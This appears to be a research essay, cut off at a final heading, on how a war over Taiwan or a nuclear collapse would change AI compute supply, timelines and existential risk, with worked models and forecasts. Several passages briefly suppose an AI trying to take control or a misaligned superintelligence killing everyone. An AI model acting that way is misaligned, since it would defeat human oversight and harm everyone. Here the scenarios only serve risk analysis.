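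An invasion would be unlikely to give China a working chip industry. Yadav and Reason, in a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, point out that China would need skilled engineers willing to keep working and a steady supply of foreign materials. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and need constant attention from specialists. After an invasion, ASML would probably stop sending parts and staff, and many of TSMC's engineers would leave if they could. China might learn something useful from the factories, but they would most likely stop producing chips for anyone.

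### What a loss of supply would do to computing power

A war would stop new chips from arriving but leave in place those already in data centres. The effect on AI therefore depends on how much computing power already exists as well as on the supply of new chips.

Suppose that the world's installed AI compute is 1 unit when the war begins and would double every year without the war. Suppose also that no chips wear out and the war destroys no data centres. Without the war, the industry would add 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, bringing the total to 8.

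An 80% fall in supply could mean two things. Factories outside Taiwan might keep expanding, so that each year's supply is 80% below what it would have been without the war. They would then add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 units in the first three years. Or they might not expand, so that supply stays at a fifth of its pre-war level. The industry added 0.5 units in the year before the war, so it would then add 0.1 units a year.

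| Years since the war began | Baseline | Supply 80% below baseline each year | Supply stuck at a fifth of its pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 (60% of baseline) | 1.1 (55%) |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 (40%) | 1.2 (30%) |
| 3 | 8 | 2.4 (30%) | 1.3 (16%) |

Computing power never shrinks in this example, but it falls further behind over time. After one year the world would be about nine months behind in the first case and ten in the second. After three years it would be about 21 and 31 months behind, respectively.

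Some of these assumptions are optimistic. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been more than doubling each year, and the faster the baseline grows, the more a loss of supply matters. If installed compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the first case would leave the world with 25% of the baseline after three years instead of 30%. Supply could also fall by more than 80%. If Taiwan makes 90% of the relevant chips and packages most of the rest, nearly all supply might stop at first.

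On the other hand, AI developers use much of their compute to serve customers, and in an emergency they could move some of it to research. If a company that normally used a quarter of its compute for research had only 40% of the total it expected, it could keep research at the planned scale for a while by raising that share to 62.5%, though it would lose customers and income. Companies would also keep running old chips that they would otherwise have replaced.

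Better algorithms would also help by letting developers get the same performance from less compute. Suppose they halve the compute needed every year. In the first case, three years of war would leave the world with 2.4 times as many chips, each eight times as productive. The total gain would be about 19 times, compared with 64 times without the war. AI would still improve a great deal, but algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms.

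Losing Taiwan's chips would probably cause a deep recession, since phones, cars and servers all need them. Investors might then have less money for AI. But demand for compute already exceeds supply, so for the first year or two the shortage of chips would probably limit AI developers more than a shortage of money.

### How long recovery would take

Estimates of recovery time range from about 20 months to 15 years, partly because they measure different things. The 20-month figure is how long other companies would take to catch up with TSMC's technology. It does not include the time needed to build enough factories to replace TSMC's output, so supply would take longer than that to return to normal.

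The most pessimistic forecast, from 2022, was that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, because Taiwan also makes materials that factories elsewhere need and its engineers have knowledge that nobody has written down. Experts who discussed the problem at the time thought that without those engineers, the world would be at least a decade behind even if it built new factories.

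These forecasts are now partly out of date. In 2022, TSMC had no working factory for advanced chips in the United States. It now has one that reportedly produces a high share of usable chips, and American workers have had two years to learn to run it. More money is also available, as TSMC's capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026, up from $41 billion in 2025. But the point about engineers still seems right, because TSMC does most of its research and development in Taiwan.

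Building capacity is slow even in peacetime. Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years, and that money spent in 2026 would add little to supply before 2028. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production. TSMC finished the building for its second in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company did not plan to start moving equipment in until the last quarter of 2026.

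A reasonable guess is that supply would partly recover in two to four years, as the Arizona factories expanded and designers moved their chips to Samsung and Intel. Replacing all of Taiwan's output might take five to ten years. Recovery could be much faster after a blockade that left the factories intact.

### Whether a war would come before advanced AI

China might attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and might do so before its leaders take AGI seriously. AI researchers who imagine a war over Taiwan often assume instead that AI would cause it. In a well-known scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, China considers invading or blockading the island only because the United States has so much more computing power.

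China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than modern AI, and the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventual unification. China's armed forces have built special landing barges and practised carrying troops on civilian ferries. Their exercises around the island could quickly turn into a blockade. President Xi Jinping is in his seventies and may want unification to be his legacy. He may also think China's chances of achieving it will get worse as its population ages and its economy slows.

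If so, anyone forecasting AI progress has to consider a large interruption that can't be predicted from trends in AI. The argument was strongest in late 2025, when some prominent forecasters didn't expect superintelligence until the 2030s. Many of them now expect it sooner, which leaves less time for a war to come first.

Xi reportedly told his military to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, and many commentators treated this as a date for war. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, calls that countdown a mirage. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. An anti-corruption campaign has left the commission that runs China's armed forces with only two active members, including Xi, down from seven. China's leaders also want to see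 whether Taiwan's election in January 2028 produces a friendlier government. One official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if it does not.

Forecasters and analysts have put numbers on the danger:

- In November 2025, forecasters gave a full-scale invasion by 2028 a 10% chance, in answer to the question that casens (2022) posed in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*
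- On the same site, 90 forecasters gave a full blockade a 40% chance by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2035.
- In May 2026, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a market in which people bet play money, stood at 32%.
- In June 2026, Continuum Economics put the chance of an invasion or full blockade during 2027 at 10%. By August it had raised its estimate for a full quarantine in 2027 or 2028 to 20%, from 10% to 15%.

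None of these figures is very reliable. The blockade question had few forecasters, and the November 2025 figures are older than the officials' new assessment. The risk also seems to depend heavily on whether China renounces force. On another Metaculus question, 19 forecasters gave an invasion by 2035 a 10% chance if it does and a 41% chance if it does not. But even the lower estimates are high for an event that could remove most of the world's supply of new AI chips.

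If the officials are right, the danger of a war over Taiwan will rise from 2028 onward, at about the time Kokotajlo expects AI to automate coding. A war may therefore be more likely during the decisive period than long before it.

### Whether AI could cause the war

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue in Lawfare that progress in AI could make Taiwan a target. People have long called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China needed its chips and would lose them in a war. But the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, so China now has less to lose. If China's leaders decided that the United States was close to a decisive lead in AI, they might attack partly to cut off the chips behind that lead. They would also have a reason to attack soon, since an attack would do less damage to American AI once the Arizona factories could operate without Taiwan.

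Stratechery makes a similar argument and therefore favours selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting Chinese companies buy directly from TSMC, so that China keeps a stake in Taiwan's factories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes such sales, which he has compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The disagreement is partly about which danger is worse, since selling chips may make an attack on Taiwan less attractive but also helps China catch up.

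Powers-Riggs and Bresnick present their case as a risk rather than a prediction. They think political considerations will matter most to Beijing, and they are unsure whether Xi believes that AGI is near. China has seemed more interested in using AI in robots and industry than in AGI. It can also slow American technology without a war, for example by restricting exports of the rare minerals chipmakers need, as it has already done.

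A deliberate attack on Taiwan's chip supply would also be less attractive to China because losing new chips would take time to slow American companies. If those companies were a year away from a decisive breakthrough, most of the chips they needed would already be in their data centres, and an attack would come too late to stop them. An attack several years earlier would work much better, but Chinese leaders would have less reason to be alarmed then. They might not reason this way in a crisis.

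American chip factories could make war more or less likely. They reduce what China would gain by cutting off Taiwan's chips. But the Stimson Center describes the silicon shield mainly as a reason for the United States to protect Taiwan, and many people in Taiwan fear that moving production to Arizona will weaken that reason. These effects will matter little for the next few years, because the United States will still get most of its advanced chips from Taiwan.

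### Who would be ahead afterwards

A war over Taiwan might not help China catch up, because China depends on Taiwan's chips too. American companies buy most of TSMC's AI chips, but Chinese companies also use chips that TSMC made for Nvidia, whether they bought them legally, smuggled them or rented them abroad. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop all sales and try harder to prevent smuggling. China would be left with its own factories, which make less powerful chips and struggle to make enough of them. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China's computing power was limited, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has delayed a model because it lacked compute.

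An example with invented numbers shows how slowly the balance might change. Suppose the United States starts with 10 units of AI compute and China with 1, and that both would have doubled every year without a war. The war cuts American chip supply to 20% of what it would have been, and China loses the half of its new chips that it doesn't make at home.

After three years the United States would have 24 units and China 4.5, reducing the American advantage from 10:1 to about 5:1. If China lost no supply, it would have 8 units, and the advantage would be 3:1. The result depends heavily on the initial advantage. If that were 5:1 and China lost no supply, it would fall to 1.5:1.

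The war could also damage factories and data centres in either country, or cut China off from the foreign equipment and materials its factories use. If neither side could make many new chips, the existing stock would matter most, and the United States has more of it. The balance would probably move towards China over several years, but an immediate Chinese lead seems unlikely. Compute is also an imperfect guide to who is ahead, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with much less of it.

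China might gain more from a settlement than from a war. It could blockade Taiwan or seize a small outlying island, then offer to stop in exchange for concessions such as looser limits on chip sales or access to technology from TSMC or ASML. An American president who did not expect AGI soon might see this as an easy way to end a crisis, and as good business for American companies. This is plausible, since President Trump has delayed an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a "negotiating chip". Such a deal would narrow the gap between the two countries in AI without slowing either of them down.

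### Government control of scarce chips

A war over Taiwan would give governments a practical reason to take control of AI. When a vital product becomes scarce in wartime, governments usually ration it. If new AI chips almost stopped arriving, officials would have to decide whether the existing ones should go to office workers, the armed forces or a national AI project. They might merge several companies' efforts because no single company had enough compute. This securitisation could happen even if nobody in government had thought much about AGI beforehand.

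A war would be more dangerous if the leaders fighting it started thinking about AGI. They might decide that AGI could win the war and launch secret projects to build it, as the Allies did with the atomic bomb. Each side would also have a strong motive to sabotage the other's data centres or attack its researchers. Enough sabotage might delay AGI considerably, but people working under those conditions would have little time for safety research.

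Yadav and Reason worried that if China gained TSMC's production, Western developers might take more risks to stay ahead, while China might develop powerful systems faster than it could regulate them. China is unlikely to capture working factories, but the same pressures could arise even if it doesn't. Either side might keep hurrying because it did not know the other was far behind, as happened in the race against Germany.

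### Whether the delay would make AI safer

The best argument that a war over Taiwan would reduce AI risk is that it could delay advanced AI more than almost any other event short of nuclear war. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed AI by a few months at most. In the stock-and-flow example, three years of reduced supply put the world about two years behind. If people used that time to solve alignment or agree on limits, the benefit could be large.

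They would have trouble using it well. Safety researchers would have to compete for scarce compute with armed forces at war. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let inspectors into their data centres during the fighting, and their distrust might last for years afterwards. A frozen conflict or a long blockade could damage trust about as much, even if few people died.

A recovery in chip supply could also be dangerous. Suppose supply in the first case of the example returned to its baseline level after two years. The industry would add 4 units to the 1.6 it had, so computing power would grow 3.5-fold in one year instead of doubling. Developers would also have two years of improvements in algorithms to apply to it. AI might then improve faster than at any time before the war, and the governments controlling it would have just been fighting each other.

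The timing of the war would probably determine whether the benefits of delaying AI outweighed the political harm. If the war began several years before the decisive period, the loss of chips would have time to slow AI development, and some of the hostility might fade before the most important choices were made. If it began in 2028 or 2029, as the officials' assessment and the shorter AI timelines make more plausible, developers might already have most of the chips they needed. In that case, the war would delay AI only a little, while increasing secrecy and racing and leaving almost no chance of an agreement.

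A war over Taiwan in the next few years seems more likely to raise AI risk than to lower it. The case for this is strongest if a blockade or settlement damages trust or strengthens China's position without stopping chip production for long. It is weakest if the war is so destructive that neither the United States nor China could continue serious AI development. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and a war on that scale might lead to their use.

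## Nuclear war or collapse, and building advanced AI a second time

A nuclear war between the United States and China could interrupt AI development for far longer than the loss of Taiwan's chips would. At worst, it would be a catastrophic setback, meaning a disaster that sets civilisation's technology back by at least a hundred years. If humanity recovered, it would have to start developing advanced AI again. This rerun would have different people in charge and perhaps little knowledge of what researchers had learned the first time.

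The timing of the disaster would matter a great deal. If humanity had already survived the arrival of advanced AI, building it again would mean facing the same danger a second time. If the disaster came earlier, the later attempt would replace the first, and the outcome could be better or worse.

### Whether recovery would make a disaster unimportant

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) lists Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan among several writers who gave priority to preventing extinction for this reason. Others, including Bostrom,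 wanted to prevent any catastrophe that would do lasting harm. Baum and colleagues found it hard to say who was right, because few people had carefully studied what would happen to civilisation in the long run.

The case for concentrating on extinction depends on the assumption that survivors of a lesser disaster would rebuild. If they would, and would carry on much as before, a disaster that killed most people would be terrible for its victims but would change little over millions of years. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AI was different from other dangers because a hostile superintelligence could seek out survivors, while some people would probably survive a nuclear war or a pandemic in bunkers.

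Nick Beckstead, who then worked on global catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, answered this view in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He accepted for the sake of argument that the very long-term future matters most. But he thought that disasters killing hundreds of millions of people were much more likely than extinction, except possibly for disasters caused by AI, and that civilisation might not fully recover from them. To use invented numbers, if such a disaster were 50 times as likely as extinction and had a 2% chance of ruining humanity's long-term prospects, it would threaten those prospects as much as extinction does.

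Beckstead thought that a full recovery was much more likely than not. His doubts came mainly from not knowing why science, wealth and tolerance have advanced faster over the last few centuries than ever before. Historians disagree about the reasons. David Christian told him that some form of industrialisation was almost inevitable once people could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought that it required an unusual scientific culture, which developed in Europe and might never have developed anywhere else.

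History offers little reassurance about disasters on this scale. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic each killed about 5% of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed at least 17%, but it struck before rapid progress had begun, so there was no such progress for it to stop. One reader pointed out that it even helped many survivors in Western Europe, because labour became scarce and wages rose. Beckstead replied that a similar disaster might have very different effects on a modern society. He compared humanity to someone who knows little about how trees grow and cannot be sure that a young tree will still reach its full height after losing 40% of its branches.

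*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people who care about the long term should not prioritize only reducing existential risk, since many actions can affect the future without changing that risk. An exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if almost every likely future were either extremely good or nearly worthless. If there are many possibilities in between, a disaster that humanity survives could still make the future much worse.

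### Whether collapse would lead to extinction

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) made one of the most detailed attempts to work out whether the collapse of civilisation would kill everyone. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's industrial food, water and power systems, along with effective government, not working for more than six months. She judged how likely each of three disasters was to cause extinction within about a generation.

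| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe climate change, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a more severe but temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and makes farming difficult or impossible in many places. Rodriguez expects survivors would at first live on stored food and other supplies, which would last longer if there were fewer survivors. This would give them time to learn to farm and fish without modern industry. Extreme cold would probably last no more than a decade, and the Southern Hemisphere might escape the worst of it.

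Any disaster would also be unlikely to kill every group of survivors. Suppose that 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000 and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the fates of the groups are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the risk of extinction would rise to 45%. But Rodriguez thinks a group that large would have at most a 90% chance of dying out, which lowers the risk to about 1 in 5,000.

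The calculation is too optimistic if one cause could destroy many groups at once, as a long nuclear winter might. Rodriguez also spent only about an hour on some parts of the question, including whether survivors could withstand later droughts and epidemics. Readers disagreed with her in both directions. One argued that losing half the population would not even cause a collapse, because each survivor would have twice as much farmland and machinery. Another thought workers might stay at home during a very deadly pandemic, causing power and food systems to fail anyway.

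Recovering modern technology would take much longer than learning to farm. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022, Rodriguez gave humanity a 97% to 99.99% chance of eventually recovering it. Her best guess was that this would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her more pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000 years. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so it would probably return. But the Industrial Revolution happened only once, although some historians think that ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to having one.

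Rodriguez calculated those odds of recovery by applying the yearly chance that humanity dies out from natural causes to the length of the recovery, so they leave out the risks of war among the survivors and permanent stagnation. By 2022 she thought stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote the draft, mostly because extreme global warming might make farming difficult for a very long time. She published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

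AI could disappear for a long time even if civilisation survived in some places. The factories that make advanced chips and their most important suppliers are all in the Northern Hemisphere. If a nuclear war destroyed them, Australia and Argentina might keep their universities and power stations but still be unable to make an AI chip for decades.

### The risk of going through it twice

The philosopher William MacAskill once argued that even if a disaster killed 99.9% of people, humanity would have well over a 95% chance of regaining today's technology. In a later essay about rerunning the "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but cannot yet reliably protect itself, he argued that recovery creates its own danger because the recovered society would have to develop advanced AI again. Such disasters may therefore matter more in the long run than the high chance of recovery seems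 to suggest.

His model concerns setbacks that happen after humanity has survived the arrival of advanced AI. It uses two probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that the first attempt ends in an existential catastrophe.
- *q* is the chance that, if it does not, a catastrophic setback follows.

In the simplest version, there is at most one setback and the rerun is exactly as dangerous as the first attempt. An existential catastrophe can then happen on the first attempt, with probability *p*. Otherwise humanity has to survive that attempt (1 − *p*), suffer a setback (*q*) and fail in the rerun (*p*). Adding the two possibilities gives

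total risk = p + (1 − p)qp

If *p* and *q* are both 10%, the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%, so the possibility of a rerun raises total risk from 10% to 10.9%. MacAskill also used Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk this century. With that estimate and the same 10% chance of a setback, the possibility of a rerun adds about 1.4 percentage points.

The model makes a bigger difference to the estimated risk from nuclear war. Ord put the chance that nuclear war would directly cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 0.1%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a catastrophic setback after advanced AI arrives, and a 10% chance that building advanced AI again then ends in existential catastrophe. Together these add 0.5 percentage points of risk (5% × 10%), five times the direct risk. MacAskill chose the 5% as an illustration and did not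 derive it from evidence about nuclear war. He published the essay as a draft after about a day's work, with heavy help from AI.

Civilisation could also collapse more than once. Let *E* be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, starting from the beginning of an attempt. If a setback returns it to exactly the same position, it faces the same *E* again:

E = p + (1 − p)qE

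Moving the terms with *E* to one side gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The expected number of attempts is 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*). The table below shows the results when each attempt has a 10% risk.

| Chance of a setback after each success | Total risk with at most one rerun | Total risk with unlimited reruns | Expected number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
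| 90% | 18.1% | 52.6% | 5.3 |

Repeated collapses hardly matter if setbacks are rare, but they could make eventual catastrophe more likely than not if setbacks are very common. The repeated model also assumes that every attempt is equally dangerous. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) separates the present time of perils from all later ones, since humanity can never return to the present one. That seems sensible, because later societies would have different institutions and would find less coal and oil that was easy to extract.

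### What could destroy civilisation after advanced AI

MacAskill describes several ways a setback could follow a successful first attempt. AI might make it easier to create a deadly disease, and protecting everyone might take years. Such a disease would probably leave some survivors, because it would not easily reach remote islands, Antarctic research stations and submarines. Countries might build far more nuclear weapons during an AI arms race and later use them. Humans might also defeat an AI that tried to take control, but only after a conflict that destroyed much of the world's infrastructure.

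He also imagines a slower decline, in which governments ban advanced AI after several frightening accidents while birth rates continue to fall. Over a few centuries the population becomes too small to maintain complicated industries, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live with simple technology. One reader doubted this, because groups that had more children would gradually replace those that had fewer.

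One objection to all these examples is that advanced AI could help prevent them. An aligned superintelligence might detect a new disease within hours, design a vaccine and stop a war before it began, while a misaligned one might kill everyone or take control. Either way, people would be unlikely to have to start again after a collapse.

MacAskill replies that this is too optimistic about how quickly a protective AI would take charge everywhere. Several governments and companies might control powerful systems and distrust each other. Their AI could reduce some dangers and increase others, for example by making a war escalate faster. Governments might eventually agree to let a trusted AI overrule them in an emergency, but the first few decades would leave plenty of time for serious mistakes.

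This is a good answer for the period just after advanced AI arrives, but it becomes less convincing as defences spread. A reader argued that a 10% chance of a setback was too high even for the early years, because robots cannot catch diseases and do not need farms. A few surviving AI systems could hold expert knowledge of almost every subject and help people rebuild. Settlements on other planets would add protection, although they could take decades to become self-sufficient.

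For AI risk, whether aligned AI systems survive a disaster also matters more than how many years of technological progress are lost. If a disaster returned most people to the technology of 1900 but left one working data centre with an aligned AI inside, humanity would have a good chance of not having to develop advanced AI a second time. A disaster that set technology back by only 10 or 20 years could make a second attempt necessary if it destroyed every aligned system.

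### What surviving once would reveal

Another objection is that *p* may not be the same for every attempt. A 10% risk could mean that each attempt to build advanced AI has the same chance of disaster, like rolling a ten-sided die. Or it could mean that alignment is either easy or almost impossible, and researchers do not yet know which. In that case, a successful first attempt would show that alignment was probably easy, and a second attempt would be safer than the first had seemed.

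The truth may be somewhere in between. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, with a 1% risk per attempt, and a 20% chance that it is hard, with a 46% risk. The overall risk of the first attempt is then 10%. If humanity survives it, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 20% to 12%, and the risk of a second attempt falls to about 6.4%. A 10% chance of a setback would then add about 0.6 points to total risk instead of 0.9. These numbers are invented, but whenever people are unsure how difficult alignment is, surviving the first attempt should somewhat lower their estimate of the risk of a second.

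MacAskill accepted this point but replied that it also applies to alignment work today, which is less useful if the problem will turn out well or badly whatever anyone does. Still, if most of the uncertainty is about how hard alignment is, his basic formula overstates the risk of a rerun. The point matters less if luck and politics decide the outcome, because a second attempt may not have the same luck or as sensible a government.

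### When the setback comes first

Nobody has built advanced AI yet, so a nuclear war in the next few years would not fit MacAskill's model. It would prevent the first attempt from finishing, and humanity would face the risk of the rerun instead of that attempt's risk. Let *s* be the chance of such a setback, *p*₁ the risk of the first attempt and *p*₂ the risk of the second. If humanity always recovers, total risk is

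(1 − s)p₁ + sp₂

Without any chance of a setback, it would be *p*₁. The difference is

change in risk = s(p₂ − p₁)

The calculation is the same as for other indirect pathways, but the affected future is a second attempt at building advanced AI. If *s* is 5%, *p*₁ is 10% and *p*₂ is 15%, the possibility of a setback adds 0.25 percentage points to AI risk. If *p*₂ is 8% instead, it reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the two attempts are equally dangerous, it doesn't change the risk.

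A setback after advanced AI always adds risk, because humanity has already survived one attempt and now faces another. The table compares the two kinds of setback, assuming that each has a 5% chance and that the first attempt has a 10% risk.

| Risk of the rerun | Setback before advanced AI | Setback after surviving advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.10 points | +0.36 points |
| 10% | No change | +0.45 points |
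| 15% | +0.25 points | +0.68 points |

Someone who expects the first attempt at advanced AI to go badly might conclude from this that a collapse beforehand would be good for humanity. Soeren Mindermann, one of Beckstead's readers, noted that people who doubt society will be ready for AI in time might even see such a disaster as the only way to a good outcome.

The formula is a poor argument for that view. It leaves out the billions of people who would die, and it assumes that civilisation is certain to recover. If there were a 3% chance that it never did, which is the pessimistic end of Rodriguez's range, and *p*₂ were 8%, total existential risk would rise by about 0.04 points instead of falling by 0.1. Governments could also delay AI by agreement without killing anyone.

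The comparison shows that an early setback would add a great deal to AI risk only if the second attempt at building advanced AI were much more dangerous than the first. The danger of the second attempt would depend on what the survivors' descendants knew, how they governed themselves and what they had learned from the disaster.

### Whether knowledge of alignment would survive

MacAskill expects most knowledge about alignment to disappear in a collapse unless people make a special effort to save it. Researchers keep nearly all of it on computers. Some solid-state drives may start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives last longer, but their moving parts wear out. Even if a copy of an aligned AI survived, people would need suitable chips and software to run it.

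Much of the useful knowledge is also in researchers' heads. They learn which training methods work and how to recognise strange behaviour, and may never write it all down. Unlike growing food, aligning an AI is a skill few people have. A disaster that killed 99% of people would probably kill most of those few, and the survivors among them would have more urgent things to do.

Several readers thought this was too gloomy. Digital files are easy to copy, so they could last a long time if people kept moving them to newer devices. Books can last for centuries. People in a recovering society would also have strong reasons to search for old knowledge, since an investor who knew which technologies had worked before could become very rich. And if alignment methods closely resemble the methods that make AI capable, people who rediscovered how to build AI might rediscover how to align it at about the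 same time.

How much people could learn from earlier AI research would depend heavily on how quickly society recovered. People who could make computers again within 50 years might still have working drives and a few elderly researchers to ask. After 3,000 years, people would probably have to rely on records stored in a durable form. GitHub, which hosts software, has stored code in an Arctic vault on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. MacAskill suggests storing the main ideas about alignment on paper, microfilm or etched metal, which people could read with simple tools.

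Saving knowledge could also make a rerun more dangerous. The most important ideas for building AI might fit in a short book, whereas a chip factory needs thousands of specialised machines and suppliers. A society that had the book long before it had the chips might develop advanced AI very soon after it could make enough chips. This would be much more dangerous if the book explained how to make AI powerful but not how to align it. However, having those methods early could give researchers decades to study small systems before anyone could build a large one.

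The timing of the setback also matters. If it came after a successful first attempt, somebody would at least have known how to align advanced AI, even if that knowledge was later lost. If a nuclear war came before then, survivors would have unfinished research at best.

### Whether democracy and humane values would return

Beckstead thought that the character of the people and institutions in charge would matter more than extra time to prepare. He worried that after a disaster, less capable and less thoughtful scientists might develop AI for an authoritarian government in a more violent world. MacAskill expressed a similar concern in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He thinks the present world is more democratic than one should expect if history ran again, and he expects survivors of a global catastrophe to be less trusting and less cooperative.

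In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) argues that both writers are too confident. The places most likely to escape the worst of a nuclear winter include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. They are far from likely targets, and the ocean would keep their coasts warmer. Democracies might therefore make up a larger share of surviving countries than they do of countries today.

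Democracies might also be better at rebuilding. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on societal collapse, reports that societies with wider political participation have tended to recover better from major catastrophes, such as large volcanic eruptions. OscarD adds that inclusive political institutions seem to help economies grow over the long run. If so, the first society to industrialise again would be more likely than the average society to be a democracy, and it would probably also be the first to build advanced AI.

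There is weaker historical evidence that democracy would reappear if it vanished. OscarD had an AI model compile a list of 74 major civilisations and found about four that seemed to have developed democratic government independently, including ancient Athens and the Iroquois. The classifications are debatable, as OscarD acknowledges. But many people rebuilding within a century or two of a modern collapse would still have books about elections and courts, and family stories about living under them.

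Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, asked people to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers. Aldred expected values to be worse in 50 of them, similar in 20 and better in 30. One respondent expected worse values in 69 and better values in one, while another thought better values slightly more likely than worse ones. Such large differences suggest that people were mostly expressing their general view of history, especially whether moral progress was luck that would be lost or a natural result of education and wealth that would return.

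Even if democracy eventually recovered, it might not do so in time. David Denkenberger, who studies how people could survive global disasters, replied to OscarD that a period of worse values could become permanent if a society developed AGI during it and the AI preserved those values. To help with AI risk, good government would have to return before the decisive period of the second attempt to build advanced AI, and the leading countries would have to be able to cooperate with each other.

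### Whether survivors would be more careful

People who knew that a technology had helped to destroy an earlier civilisation might handle it very cautiously. Beckstead doubted that such lessons would spread from one danger to another. The 1918 influenza pandemic gave later governments a reason to prepare for disease, but they learned little from it about nuclear weapons. MacAskill doubted that it had led to much preparation even for disease, since the world was not ready for COVID-19. A reader disagreed, pointing out that scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, partly because of experience with earlier diseases.

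By this reasoning, survivors of a nuclear war over Taiwan would learn to fear nuclear weapons more than AI. They might learn more about AI if they believed a race to build it had caused the war. A failed takeover by an AI would give the clearest warning, but it would be the least likely of these disasters to leave anyone willing to study AI openly. After several centuries, any of these lessons might have become legend.

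A recovering society would also know that advanced AI was possible and extremely valuable, which today's developers had to find out for themselves, so governments might start racing to build it earlier. If they knew that their ancestors had built aligned AI and survived, they might even assume it was safe to do so again.

Mindermann argued that extra time could improve institutions as well as technical knowledge. Beckstead accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to expect a disaster to slow technology more than it slowed social progress. A society might take 200 years to rebuild its industry and still be no wiser than the present one when it develops advanced AI.

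MacAskill expects a rerun to be more dangerous because he thinks humanity is handling AI unusually well at the moment, though he calls this a low standard. If the present attempt is better than average, the next one will probably be worse. In his example, the first attempt has a 5% risk and the rerun has a 20% risk. A 10% chance of a setback after advanced AI would then add about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original risk. By the formula for setbacks before advanced AI, the same chance of one would add 1.5 points.

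The same reasoning gives a different result for someone who thinks today's companies and governments are unusually reckless. If the first attempt had a 30% risk and the rerun 20%, a 10% chance of a setback before advanced AI was built would reduce AI risk by 1 point, while the same chance afterwards would still add 1.4 points. We have no good way to tell whether the present attempt is better or worse than average, because it is humanity's first and is not finished.

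## How wars and disasters enter AI forecasts and priorities

How much a war or pandemic adds to AI risk depends on how likely it is to happen before advanced AI arrives, and therefore on when advanced AI arrives. Forecasters of that date treat such events very differently. Some assume that no disaster will interrupt research. Others list disasters among the things that might happen first, and one much-debated estimate multiplies together a separate probability for each kind of disaster.

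### Forecasts that assume no disaster

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asking them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used the same condition. Its combined forecast, from 1,714 answers, gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

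People often quote these dates without the condition that no major disruption occurs, and leaving it out can matter a lot. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a major disruption before 2047, and that it would cut the chance of human-level AI by then from 50% to 25%. The overall chance would be 70% × 50% + 30% × 25%, or 42.5%. The condition is also vague. Most experts would probably count a nuclear war as a major disruption, but it is hard to guess whether they would count a blockade of Taiwan.

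The AI Futures Project admitted in 2026 that it had not been clear about what its forecast dates meant. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but its members had not thought much about these, and some had explicitly excluded them. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so anyone who expects a war or a strict law has to adjust the dates themselves.

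### Kokotajlo's random futures

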